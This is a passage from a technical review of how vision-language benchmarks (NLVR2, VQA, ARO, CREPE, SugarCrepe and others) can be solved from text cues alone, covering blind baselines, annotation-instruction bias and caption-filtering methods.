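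Swapping in the wrong image can mislead a model, however, so the test can understate what the model could guess from the question. On the counting questions about COCO photographs, models scored 22% with both the question and the image replaced but only 4% with the right question and the wrong image. A model asked to count giraffes in a picture that has none probably picks the smallest number offered, which is rarely right because people tend to ask about things that are in the picture.

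The researchers also showed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a few mismatched images and questions, with "None" among the options. The models still gave confident answers. One question asked for the air temperature on a cold, rainy day and offered the options salty, sour, sweet and none. One model treated the question as a distraction and chose "sour".

### Removing the interaction from a model's answers

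Swapping one input at a time does not show how well a model could do by using both inputs separately and adding up the evidence. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, devised a test for this, which they call EMAP. They run a trained model on every combination of text and image in the test set, including mismatched ones. For each text *t* they average the model's scores over all images, and for each image *v* they average over all texts. The new prediction is

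$$\hat f(t,v)=\bar f(t,\cdot)+\bar f(\cdot,v)-\bar f$$

where the last term is the average over all combinations. The formula keeps what the text contributes whatever the image, and what the image contributes whatever the text, and discards the rest. For example, suppose that a model gives +1 to two matching sentence-image combinations and −1 to the two mismatched ones. Every average is then zero, so the new prediction is zero for all four and the model's skill disappears.

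When this test removed the interaction between image and text, LXMERT's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA v2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Always giving the most common answer would score 23.4% and 18.1%, respectively. LXMERT did combine the two inputs, but it still scored well above this baseline without doing so. On seven tasks made from social-media posts without balancing, removing the interaction often made little or no difference, even for models that outperformed simpler ones.

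A third method divides the information behind a model's answers into what the image and text share, what only one of them provides, and what comes only from combining them, called synergy, which Ma and Narayanan also estimated. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) applied it to 26 models on four benchmarks. Synergy was high on POPE and MMBench, and lower on a medical benchmark and on Reefknot, where models relied more on the text. Reefknot and POPE both test whether models describe things that aren't in the image, so models can use the image and text differently on benchmarks with the same purpose. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) reports the same contrast between Reefknot and POPE for 20 models.

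The result for MMBench seems to contradict that of Madaan and colleagues, whose models hardly needed the question. This is probably because Xiu and colleagues replaced all the text with noise, including the answer options. They therefore count a model that combines the image with the options as using both inputs, while Madaan and colleagues attribute the same behaviour to the image. Keeping the options is a better way to check whether a benchmark tests understanding of the question, because they are always there in the real test. The two studies also measure different things, since Xiu and colleagues analyse models' answers whether or not they are correct.

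Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, estimated how much each piece of the input contributed to a model's answer, then added up the contributions separately for the text and the image. In all four models they tested, the text contributed more on every task. That alone is not evidence of a shortcut, because a model has to read a caption carefully to judge it and could still be using the image carefully too.

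### Scores by type of reasoning

Suhr and colleagues released scripts that break down a model's NLVR2 score by the phenomena they marked in the 800 sentences. The results are imprecise for rare phenomena. For example, only about 64 of the sentences contain a comparative, and they appear in roughly 220 examples, so an accuracy of 80% on those examples would have a margin of error of at least plus or minus five points.

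Parcalabescu and Frank report separate scores for each phenomenon in VALSE, a benchmark that changes a small phrase in a caption to make it wrong. When models had to decide whether a single sentence matched a photograph, mPLUG-Owl3, the newest of the four, scored 95% on whether something exists, 73% on replaced actions and 59% on spatial relations, where chance is 50%. Its score on spatial relations was 84% when it was given the right and wrong captions together and had to choose between them. Part of that gain may come from the wording, because a model that is given both captions can compare them without using the photograph.

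A test's format can also hide all differences between phenomena. BakLLaVA, another of the four, scored exactly 50% on every phenomenon in the single-sentence test because it rejected every caption. When choosing between two captions, it averaged 83%.

*MIRAGE* (2025) tested counting and spatial relations separately and then together, for example by asking how many objects are in a certain position. Even large models such as Qwen2.5VL-72B scored about 20 points lower on the combined questions than on relations alone. This matters for a list like the one for NLVR2, because a sentence with both a count and a relation can be much harder than the separate scores suggest.

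Vision-language models often struggle with left and right. In *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, Claude 4.6 correctly answered 76% of "left of" and 83% of "right of" questions, but 93% of questions about what is in front. The paper suggests that these are easier to guess from language alone. It also reports perfect scores for "behind" and "next to", but these are based on three and eight examples respectively. *Referring Expressions as a Lens into Spatial Language Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) likewise found that general models did better on vague relations such as nearness than on directions.

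*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) links such weaknesses to what people tend to write in captions. Left and right depend on the writer's point of view, so writers prefer "next to". They count small groups but write "several" for large ones, and models count small numbers better. NLVR2's writers had a reason to be more precise, because a vague description might also fit the unselected pairs.

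The same paper found that CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions, ignores negation completely. On phrases with "not", CLIP gave the answer that would be correct if the "not" were missing, so its accuracy was about 100% minus its accuracy on phrases without "not". NLVR2 could expose this failure, but its overall score would barely show it, because only 9.6% of the sentences contain a negation. A model that ignored every "not" but understood everything else could still score about 90%.

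Scores by type also need a baseline for each type. On COCO photographs with nothing swapped, Madaan and colleagues' models scored higher on relative location (88%) than on counting (74%), but they gained less on location from having the correct inputs. They still got 54% of the location questions right with the wrong photograph, so the correct one added 34 points. On counting, their best score with any input swapped was 22%, so having both correct inputs added 52. Subtracting the baselines also reversed the order on a second set of photographs, ADE, where the models gained 25 points on location and 30 on counting.

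## Does changing the writing instructions change what can be answered blind?

All of NLVR2's writers received the same guidelines, so an audit can count how often they broke a rule but can't show what they would have written without it. Finding that out requires changing the instructions while keeping the task the same. Researchers have done this with human writers, mostly on text without images, and with language models that write questions.

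### Examples that writers imitate

Instructions for crowd workers usually describe the task briefly and give a few examples. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, suspected that writers copy the wording of these examples, an effect they call instruction bias. They gathered the instructions for 14 English datasets, mostly for question answering. In each set of examples, they looked by hand for recurring phrases of two or more words, merged similar ones and kept the most frequent as the dominant pattern. In MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, all three examples about the length of events asked "how long did". They widened this to "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb and searched the finished dataset for it.

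On average, a dataset's dominant pattern appeared in 72.7% of its instruction examples, 59% of its training items and 62% of its test items. In 10 of the 14 datasets, the pattern covered more than half of the instruction examples. These averages count MC-TACO five times, once for each kind of question about time, and each kind had only two or three instruction examples. Counting each dataset once lowers the averages to about 65% of the instruction examples and 56% of the test items.

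The shares alone don't prove copying, because the examples might be typical questions. In four of the datasets, the pattern is "what" followed by an auxiliary verb, a common way to start a question in English. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets for similar tasks have different patterns, each matching its own instructions. They compare QASC, where "What is" dominates, with HotpotQA. But their HotpotQA pattern also covers questions that begin with "What is".

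A small experiment gives better evidence. Ten graduate students each wrote five questions for two of the tasks, from instructions with or without examples. In MC-TACO, 68% of the questions about the length of events used "how long" when the instructions had examples, compared with 38% when they didn't. In Quoref, a dataset about what the expressions in a passage refer to, the share using "What is the name" was 32% with examples and 8% without. Without examples, the number of different patterns also rose from four to ten in MC-TACO and from five to nine in Quoref. Each figure probably rests on about fifty questions, but the differences are large. Some of the repetition in MC-TACO is just how people ask about duration, since 38% of the questions used "how long" even without examples.

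Parmar and colleagues then measured how the pattern affects performance on seven datasets, mostly with T5, a language model from 2019. When they trained the smaller version only on items with the pattern, its F1 score, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the correct one, was 55.9 on test items with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. A large part of this gap comes from DROP, a dataset of arithmetic questions about passages, where a different model fell from 75.7 to 31.8. Without DROP the gap is about nine points, and for the larger T5 it is less than five. Training on all the items narrowed the gap to four points for the smaller models and 1.4 for the larger one. Current models are far larger than T5, so they may be even less sensitive to the pattern.

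A repeated opening makes the test narrower, but it becomes an annotation artifact that helps a model answer blind only when it goes with a particular answer. That happened in SNLI, where words from the guidelines' example of entailment came to signal entailment, so examples in writing instructions can introduce a cue. NLVR2's guidelines also included examples, in this case of sentences to avoid. A phrase that its writers picked up from the guidelines would appear with both answers, so it could reduce the variety of reasoning in the dataset but not reveal the label.

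Parmar and colleagues advise researchers to vary their examples, for instance by showing each writer a different random sample from a growing pool, and to watch for repeated patterns during collection. Simply adding more examples may not help. In the five datasets where writers used the pattern more often than the instructions did, the instructions had between 7 and 18 examples, compared with an average of about eight.

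### Five sets of instructions for one task

Parmar and colleagues mostly compared datasets that differ in many ways. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) changed only the instructions, keeping the same pool of writers and the same task, natural language inference, as in SNLI. Nineteen professional annotators, about ten on each set of instructions, produced 8,500 training examples per set. The researchers then trained a language model on the hypotheses alone.

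| What the writer was asked to do | Labels | Hypothesis-only accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Write three sentences from scratch (baseline) | 3 | 57.9 |
| The same, with a whole paragraph as the premise | 3 | 48.3 |
| Edit three copies of the premise | 3 | 40.4 |
| Edit three copies of a sentence similar to the premise | 3 | 45.1 |
| Write sentences that fit the premise but not a similar one | 2 | 56.9 |

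Guessing would score about 33% with three labels and 50% with two. Having writers edit a copy of the premise removed most of the link between particular words and labels. In the baseline data, 231 of the 255 hypotheses containing "never" were contradictions. In the edited data, the word most closely tied to a label was "years", and only 135 of its 239 uses were in neutral hypotheses. A writer who starts from a finished sentence and changes a few words has less need for stock phrases.

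Sloppier labels could also have lowered these scores, but they can't explain much of the drop. A model that saw both sentences lost only two points on the edited data, while the hypothesis-only model lost more than 17. A weakness of the study is that the same people often worked on several sets of instructions in turn, so they had more practice by the later sets. Throughout, the researchers also gave them feedback to avoid habits such as writing shorter sentences for entailment.

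Bowman and colleagues took the last set of instructions in the table from NLVR2. The writer saw a premise and a similar "distractor" premise, then wrote one sentence that was true only of the first and another that was false only of the first. The finished dataset leaves out the distractor, so each sentence appears once, with one label. The hypothesis-only model still beat chance by about seven points, compared with 12 for a two-label sample of MultiNLI of the same size. With as few as 300 test examples, that difference could be due to chance. "Only" appeared with the contradiction label in 176 of 228 cases, and "no" in 102 of 135.

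NLVR2 combines two methods that have different effects. Requiring writers to tell similar cases apart may make them less predictable, but it leaves cues in the text. The text-only baseline stays at chance because NLVR2 also keeps the unselected pairs in the dataset.

Reducing the cues did not produce better training data. A language model averaged 72.2 on eight other language tasks after training on the baseline examples, between 69.2 and 70.3 after training on the four alternatives, and 67.3 with none of this training. Bowman and colleagues concluded that artifacts are a tolerable side effect in training data, and that the new instructions may be more useful for writing tests.

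### The same instructions given to a language model

Researchers increasingly ask language models to write test items, so the writer can change while the instructions stay the same. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's original instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. A BERT classifier that saw only the hypotheses got between 86% and 96% of the labels right, compared with 72% for hypotheses written by people.

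In a manual check, the researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself, but with only 84% of Mistral's. However, the models' sentences were repetitive. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly as a contradiction. For each model's data, a simple classifier that used only ten words scored above 60%, while on SNLI a ten-word classifier barely beat always guessing the most common label. SNLI's many crowd workers had different habits that partly cancelled out, whereas a single model repeats the same patterns throughout its data.

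The models also copied words from the examples in the prompt. Llama used "someone", which appears in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis, 4,092 times, almost always in neutral hypotheses. Mistral used "There" 16,707 times, 99% of them in entailed hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that this too comes from an example in the prompt. The same risk applies to SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose makers prompted a language model to write wrong captions.

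### Four prompts for the same image

Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, varied the instructions for writing questions about images. They took 540 images, including charts, documents and photographs, and their original questions from 21 public benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions about each image, each from a different prompt.

Eleven models answered the questions with the images. Six of them, all small and openly available, also answered without the images. Another language model, Qwen3-14B, judged whether each answer matched the reference answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the six small models.

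| What the question writer received | With image (%) | Without image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark question, not rewritten | 50.3 | 6.4 |
| Image and original question | 24.0 | 3.5 |
| Image and sub-questions, generated all at once | 33.2 | 5.7 |
| Image, original question and sub-questions from a chat | 38.7 | 7.7 |
| Image only | 18.2 | 3.0 |

Removing the image lowered scores on the original questions by between 34 points (Llama 3.2 11B) and 61 points (Qwen3.5-9B). No model scored above 10% without the image on any set.

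The prompt slightly affected what the models could answer blind. All six scored lower on the image-only questions than on the questions built from a chat, by about five points on average, or roughly 25 questions out of 540. A question that combines several details probably reveals more about the picture. But the original questions left little room for improvement, because the models could answer only 6.4% of them blind.

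That figure is surprisingly low for public benchmark questions. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so probably either most of the questions weren't multiple choice or the models often refused to answer without an image, as some did in Brown and colleagues' blind tests.

The four prompts differed in their instructions as well as in the material the writer received, although Singla and colleagues describe the material as the only difference. The image-only prompt told the writer not to describe or hint at what the image shows. The other three replaced this rule with an instruction to build on the original question or the sub-questions. The small advantage of the image-only questions could therefore come from the rule, the missing text or both.

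The much larger drop in accuracy *with* the image, from 50.3% to 18.2%, is weak evidence that models had relied on the wording of the original questions. All four prompts asked for "extremely challenging" questions, so the new ones were harder for other reasons too. The writer also made more mistakes on the image-only questions, where human reviewers corrected 42.8% of its reference answers, compared with between 12% and 22% for the other three sets. The stronger models' with-image scores are also uncertain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 31.6% on the image-only questions overall, but the paper's separate scores for each image category would average about 48%.

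The experiment used one model as the writer and an automatic judge. Singla and colleagues did not run the large proprietary models without images, partly because of the cost. Those models know more about the world, so they might guess better. The questions needed short answers, so the results may not carry over to true-or-false sentences like those in NLVR2, where a small cue can lift a system above 50%.

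Singla and colleagues also did not train a text-only model on the new questions. Doing so might have exposed habits in how the writer asked them. The writer saw each image before asking about it, as VQA's writers did, so visual priming bias could have affected its choice of questions. Proebsting and Poliak did train classifiers on model-written text and found strong cues in it.

### NLVR2's method under other rules

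Nobody seems to have repeated NLVR2's writing task with and without its list of sentences to avoid. The closest substitute for that experiment is MaRVL, which used one main rule instead of the list.

To check MaRVL's labels, Liu and colleagues had two new people relabel 200 examples in each language, and on average they agreed with the writers 96% of the time. But the main results include no text-only or image-only baseline, and the researchers do not report how many sentences mention an object that is missing from the unselected pairs.

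A text-only baseline would have added little, because MaRVL balances its sentences the way NLVR2 does. An image-only baseline and a count of missing objects would have been more informative.

The transfer results are an indirect check. Liu and colleagues trained seven models on NLVR2 and tested them on MaRVL's sentences, translated into English. The models scored 71–74% on NLVR2 but averaged 62–65% on MaRVL, and their consistency fell from 34–38% to 15–19%. Poor translation explains little of the drop, because replacing the machine translation of the Chinese sentences with a human one raised most scores by only one or two points. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to unfamiliar concepts and images. Models that had learned shortcuts specific to NLVR2's writers would also lose accuracy on sentences by other writers, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

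*M5* (Schneider and Sitaram, 2024) introduced another dataset, M5-VGR. According to *Multilingual Vision-Language Models, A Survey* (2025), it follows MaRVL's format and covers 13 languages, including Berber. Checking for artifacts is harder in multilingual datasets like these. Liu and colleagues did not speak all of MaRVL's languages and could find only two to four qualified writers for each, so they warn that one writer's habits may affect the data more.

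## Captions with one altered word: ARO, CREPE and SugarCrepe

A program can easily produce a false sentence by altering a true caption, and several widely used benchmarks use this method. The model receives a photograph and two or more captions and has to pick the one that describes the photograph. The wrong captions, called hard negatives, differ only slightly from the right one, so recognising the main objects isn't enough.

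The best-known benchmarks of this kind are ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), CREPE (Compositional REPresentation Evaluation) and VL-CheckList, all from 2022. The programs that alter their captions follow four simple rules.

| Rule | What the program does | Used in | A caption it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | Exchanges one object, attribute or relation for another | VL-CheckList, CREPE | Olives and grape inside a plate. |
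| Swap | Exchanges two words of the caption | ARO, CREPE | The grass is eating the horse. |
| Shuffle | Reorders the words | ARO | Books the looking at people are. |
| Negate | Adds "no" or "not" | CREPE | A red fire not hydrant on a city sidewalk. |

None of these rules depends on what horses eat, so anyone can reject the second caption without seeing the photograph. In NLVR2 and VQA v2, the same text appears with different correct answers, so its wording is no clue to the answer. Here the program's captions are always wrong, so anything that distinguishes them from the true captions, which mostly come from people's descriptions, reveals the answer.

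### Two blind models against seventeen versions of CLIP

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured how much this reveals using two text-only models. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is, and a small classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical. Each model picked the caption it scored higher. Hsieh and colleagues compared them with 17 versions of CLIP, which also received the photographs. The table gives accuracy on all ten tasks in the three benchmarks.

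| Task | Chance | Vera | Grammar model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replace | 16.7 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 27.6 |
| CREPE, swap | 16.7 | 70.8 | 50.9 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, negate | 16.7 | 66.2 | 9.8 | 31.3 |
| ARO, relations | 50 | 61.7 | 59.6 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 50 | 82.6 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| ARO, shuffled COCO captions | 20 | 59.8 | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, shuffled Flickr captions | 20 | 63.5 | 76.3 | 52.5 |
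| VL-CheckList, objects | 50 | 82.5 | 58.0 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 50 | 74.0 | 52.4 | 70.4 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 50 | 85.7 | 68.5 | 77.0 |

On nine of the ten tasks, one of the blind models beat every version of CLIP. The exception was replaced objects in VL-CheckList. The grammar model did best on shuffled captions and Vera did best on the rest. This fits the rules used to write the captions, since swapping two nouns usually leaves a grammatical sentence that makes no sense.

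General language models do even better on ARO. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) had OPT, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, choose the most probable caption. It got 98.6% of the shuffled Flickr captions right, where chance is 20%. *The Role of Linguistic Priors in Measuring Compositional Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that even the 2019 language model GPT-2 beat vision-language models on ARO's relation task.

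### Do models that see the photograph use the cue?

These results show that a system could pass the tests without looking at a photograph, but CLIP's scores suggest that it didn't do so. On the shuffled Flickr captions, a grammar check alone scored 76.3%, while no CLIP model scored above 52.5%. CLIP learned to match photographs with captions, which does little to make it score a fluent caption above a garbled one containing the same words. Its low scores are therefore still evidence of a weakness, but a high score on ARO is poor evidence of compositional reasoning.

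Models that generate text are more affected by the cue. Lin and colleagues studied BLIP, which has a component that judges whether an image and a caption match. With this component, BLIP scored 51.3% on the shuffled Flickr captions. BLIP can also write captions, so they computed the probability that it would write each caption for the photograph and picked the more probable one, which raised the score to 99.5%. When they replaced the photograph with random noise, BLIP still scored 99.1%, so nearly all of the improvement came from its knowledge of what captions usually look like. The photograph mattered more on ARO's attribute task, where BLIP scored 95.3% with it and 80.7% with noise.

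Lin and colleagues then reduced the influence of this language prior. If *t* is a caption and *i* the image, they scored each caption by

$$\frac{P(t\mid i)}{P(t)^{\alpha}}$$

where P(t) is the caption's probability without a real image, estimated from a few noise images. Setting α to 0 keeps the prior, and setting it to 1 divides it out completely. With α at 1, BLIP's score on the shuffled Flickr captions fell from 99.5% to 44.5%. The same model, given the same photographs, can therefore look nearly perfect or quite poor on ARO depending on how researchers compute its score.

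### SugarCrepe: asking a language model for sensible mistakes

Hsieh and colleagues built SugarCrepe to remove the cues they had found. They started from human captions of COCO photographs and made one false caption for each item, in three steps.

First, they had ChatGPT write the false captions. To replace a noun, for example, ChatGPT listed the nouns in the caption, picked one at random and exchanged it for another. The prompt set three requirements for the new sentence:

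- it must describe a scene as different as possible from the original
- it must be fluent and grammatically correct
- it must make logical sense

The last two requirements address the faults in the older benchmarks, and the first makes it more likely that the new caption is false. The prompt also contained several worked examples, such as changing the man in a caption about a man making pizzas in a kitchen to a woman. Hsieh and colleagues raised ChatGPT's randomness setting for choosing the replacement word to get more varied captions.

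For swaps, ChatGPT first had to decide whether the caption contained two nouns or adjectives that could sensibly change places. SugarCrepe also has a new type of item, in which ChatGPT adds an object or attribute to the caption. Hsieh and colleagues left out shuffling because it almost never gives a fluent sentence, and negation because "no" and "not" would point to the false caption, much as they pointed to contradiction in SNLI.

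Next, people compared the captions with the photographs and removed any "false" caption that was true. If a caption mentions a man and a child on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" may leave it correct. A program can't detect this from the text.

The last step, adversarial refinement, removes items until the two blind models do no better than chance. For each item, Hsieh and colleagues subtracted Vera's score for the false caption from its score for the true one, and did the same with the grammar model's scores. A gap above zero means the model would pick the right caption. They placed every item on a grid according to its two gaps. The example grid below has only four cells and uses invented counts for 100 items.

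| | Grammar gap below zero | Grammar gap above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Vera gap above zero | 25 | 50 |
| Vera gap below zero | 10 | 15 |

Vera would get 75 of these items right and the grammar model 65. The algorithm pairs each cell with the one diagonally opposite, where both gaps have the reverse sign, and randomly discards items from the fuller cell until the two are equal. It keeps 10 of the 50 items in one cell to match the 10 in its opposite, and 15 of the 25 in another to match the 15 in its opposite. Each model gets 25 of the remaining 50 items right.

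Four cells would not be enough. Suppose the 10 items kept from the top right all had large gaps and the 10 from the bottom left had tiny ones. A system could then pick the caption the two models score higher when the gaps are large and the other caption when they are tiny, and it would be right on all 20. The real grid has 100 × 100 cells, so the algorithm matches only items whose gaps are almost the same size. A system that knows only these two scores can then do little better than chance, however it combines them, because for every item where the scores favour the true caption there is another where they favour the false one by about as much.

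SugarCrepe's final set has 7,512 items: 3,846 with a replaced word or phrase, 912 with a swap and 2,754 with an addition. On each type, the grammar model scores 50.0% and Vera between 49.2% and 49.6%, while people score at least 97%. Hsieh and colleagues also had someone compare 100 pairs of swapped captions. SugarCrepe's caption made more sense in 68 pairs and the program's caption in four.

### Training on a program's mistakes

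Some researchers had tried to improve CLIP by training it on hard negatives made by the same kind of program. This approach, called NegCLIP, greatly raised scores on the older benchmarks. To test whether the improvement was real, Hsieh and colleagues also applied the older programs to COCO captions, which gave them two tests on the same kind of material. The table shows the accuracy of a CLIP model after further training on COCO, with and without hard negatives.

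| | Replace, by program | Replace, SugarCrepe | Swap, by program | Swap, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without hard negatives | 77.1 | 84.8 | 68.8 | 70.8 |
| Trained on program-made negatives of the same type | 94.5 | 88.3 | 94.5 | 76.2 |
| People | 95.3 | 98.7 | 100 | 99.5 |

Training on program-made swaps added 26 points on swaps made by the same program and about five on SugarCrepe's. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to spot artifacts. That is plausible, but a model can also do worse because the test differs from its training data, and this comparison can't separate the two effects. Either way, the near-human scores on program-made captions overstated the progress.

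### The audit of 17 benchmarks

In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks of compositional reasoning, including SugarCrepe and VALSE, and found text cues in many of them. In benchmarks where the model chooses between images, they found that generated images used as wrong answers are easy to tell from real photographs. They report blind scores in detail for SugarCrepe, VALSE and VL-CheckList.

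One of their blind models was LLaMA2-13B, a general language model. It chose the caption with the higher likelihood, which they computed in two ways. For a caption *C* made of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words),

$$L_{\text{raw}}(C)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(c_k\mid c_1,\dots,c_{k-1}),\qquad L_{\text{norm}}(C)=\frac{L_{\text{raw}}(C)}{n}$$

Every probability is at most 1, so every logarithm in the sum is zero or negative, and extra words usually lower the total. For example, the nine-word caption "An elephant standing under the shade of a tree", from SugarCrepe's prompts, might have a raw likelihood of −27. Adding "and a squirrel" after "elephant" might lower it to −33. The true caption has the higher raw likelihood, but the false one has the higher average per word, −2.75 against −3, because the added words are fairly easy to predict.

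In all of SugarCrepe's "add" items, the false caption is longer than the true one. The refinement could not remove this cue because neither of the models it uses measures length. The next table shows some of the results. BlindCap is a captioning model that Udandarao and colleagues trained themselves and tested on the captions alone, using the normalised likelihood.

| Model | Add object | Replace object | Replace relation | Swap attribute | Average of all 7 types |
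|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with the photograph | 77.2 | 90.9 | 69.2 | 64.0 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA, normalised | 16.3 | 43.2 | 63.6 | 71.5 | 52.5 |
| LLaMA, raw | 92.0 | 46.3 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 70.9 |
| BlindCap, trained on text only | 97.5 | 58.2 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 78.8 |
| BlindCap, trained on images and text, then on COCO | 97.8 | 71.6 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 82.4 |

LLaMA's raw likelihood also scored 93.6% on added attributes. The prompt may have contributed, because it told ChatGPT to add a "plausible but uncommon" attribute, and language models assign lower likelihood to uncommon attributes. But added objects are almost as easy without that instruction, so caption length probably matters more.

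The normalised score of 16.3% on added objects is as informative as a score of 83.7%, because the test has two options and a system that always chose the less likely caption would get 83.7%.

Much of the blind models' lead comes from the "add" items. On average over the other five types, CLIP scores 73.1%, raw LLaMA 62.2% and the best BlindCap 76.0%. CLIP is well ahead of every blind model on replaced objects, so the photograph helps there. The extra training on COCO raised BlindCap's average by three or four points, probably because SugarCrepe's true captions come from COCO and the model had learned how COCO's annotators write.

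On VL-CheckList the best blind model averaged 79.2%, against 71.6% for CLIP. On VALSE the best of six blind scores was 65.4%, against 64.0% for CLIP. Picking the best of six favors the blind models, so this 1.4-point margin amounts to a tie. The CLIP model was also fairly small and dates from 2021. As with ARO, the comparison shows how weak the tests are but doesn't show how CLIP arrived at its answers.

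### Why filtering with two models was not enough

Udandarao and colleagues also tested the grammar model that Hsieh and colleagues had used for the refinement, along with two other versions of DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on different tasks. The grammar model averaged 52.7% on SugarCrepe, while the versions trained to recognise paraphrases and duplicate questions averaged 67.8% and 68.5%. Neither of those tasks has much to do with whether a caption is sensible, and both models did far better on added objects (88.5% and 96.6%) than on replaced relations (about 63%), so they may largely have been responding to caption length. Flan-T5-XL, an unrelated language model, reached 79.5%.

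The audit doesn't test Vera, the other model used for refinement, and it describes the problem as reliance on a single model, although SugarCrepe used two. The criticism still holds, because balancing the scores of two models leaves in place every cue that those models don't measure. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that the two biases they identified might not cover everything a model could exploit.

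Lin and colleagues had earlier tested Flan-T5 on SugarCrepe and found almost no cue in the text, with scores of 51.4% on replaced words, 57.6% on swaps and 40.9% on additions. Length normalisation, which hides the cue in longer captions, is the most likely reason for the difference. Even a capable language model can therefore make a benchmark look clean if researchers compute its likelihoods in only one way. Feng and colleagues' warning about failed baselines applies here too.

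Lin and colleagues found a language cue in SugarCrepe. BLIP scored between 70.9% and 77.1% on the three kinds of item when it received noise instead of photographs. When they divided out the language prior completely, BLIP's score with the real photographs fell, for example from 93.3% to 83.2% on replaced words. The prior still helps on SugarCrepe, although far less than on ARO's shuffled captions.

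### Testing the four recommendations

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, either all real or all generated. A shared source is not enough, since Proebsting and Poliak's classifier could infer labels even from hypotheses written by a single language model. Each caption must be equally likely to be the true one when read without the image.

*Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) comes closer to this. Its program picks objects and colours, writes a caption such as "a red cube and a blue sphere", and has an image generator draw it. The program then swaps the colours to make the false caption, so both captions have the same length and structure. The image generator is the weak point. Only about 26% of the plain two-colour images passed the automatic checks, and the generator drew "over" more successfully than "under". If it also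 draws a lamp over a table more reliably than a table over a lamp, the true captions left after the checks will again be the more plausible ones.

In a harder version, the false captions can also repeat an object or a colour, as in "a red cube and a red sphere". With two objects there are 16 possible captions, and only four of them repeat nothing. A blind system that knew true captions never repeat anything could raise its chance of picking the right one from 1 in 16 to 1 in 4. Sbrolli and colleagues found that the models they tested often favoured captions with repeats, so the models don't use this cue.

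*HNC* (2026) applies the same principle to real photographs. Its program fills the same template for the true and the false caption. It draws the replacement word according to how often words occur in the true captions, because a word that appeared mostly in false captions would reveal the answer without the image.

Udandarao and colleagues also recommend using several true or false captions for each image. This lowers the score from guessing, but models can still use the cue. CREPE had five false captions per image, yet OPT got 72.7% of the swaps right without the images. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes SugarCrepe++, a later version of SugarCrepe that gives each image two true captions and counts an answer as correct only if both score higher than the false one. Guessing then succeeds a third of the time instead of half, but a model without the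 image would still be right whenever it scored the false caption below both true ones.

The recommendation that works by design is to match several captions with several images at once, as Winoground's group score does. A blind model has to choose the same caption for both images, so it gets one of them wrong. However, this method needs an image that fits the false caption, which is difficult to find, and SugarCrepe has no such images.

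The remaining recommendation is to filter with more than one model, which helps only to the extent that the added models detect different cues.

### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks to compare models. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports results on ARO and SugarCrepe, and Pham and colleagues use SugarCrepe and SugarCrepe++ to rank models similar to CLIP. A higher score on ARO or SugarCrepe does not necessarily mean that a system has become better at connecting text with images. In *Whispers from the Neighbors*, Vo, Shoer and Penamakuri (2026) let models like CLIP compare each caption with the photograph and with other human descriptions of it. Scores improved on both benchmarks, but they found that the gains came from matching text with text.

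*Where Does Composition Break?* (Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and reports the newest SugarCrepe scores. Qwen3-VL-8B got 94.7%, Gemma3-12B 91.3% and BLIP 92.9%. These scores are above the best blind average of 82.4%, but the paper and the audit don't measure in quite the same way. The paper reports 81.0% for the CLIP model that scored 72.9% in the audit, and averaging over items instead of over types would raise the audit's figure only to about 77%. If the difference in method also added about 8 points to the newer models' scores, Qwen's lead over the best blind model would shrink from about 12 points to about four.

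Gandhi and colleagues also question what a gain on SugarCrepe means. They tested whether models could recognise a single detail in a short caption ("There is a dark brown sofa") and the same detail within a longer one. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on hard negatives, had the largest gain on SugarCrepe of the versions they tried, from 81.0% to 87.0%. It also became better at recognising details, but it lost 3.7% of its accuracy when the detail was part of a longer caption, slightly more than the 2.3% lost by the original CLIP.

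For their own benchmark, SCoDA, Gandhi and colleagues used a program to replace one detail at a time in captions of real photographs, and discarded replacements that made a caption much more or much less likely. The limit still let one caption be about 150 times as probable as the other, or 3,000 times for relations, and GPT-2 could pick the true caption up to 75% of the time. They then balanced the data by removing items until Vera, a grammar model and GPT-2 all scored about 50%, which left only 27% to 45% of the full-caption questions, depending on the type of caption.

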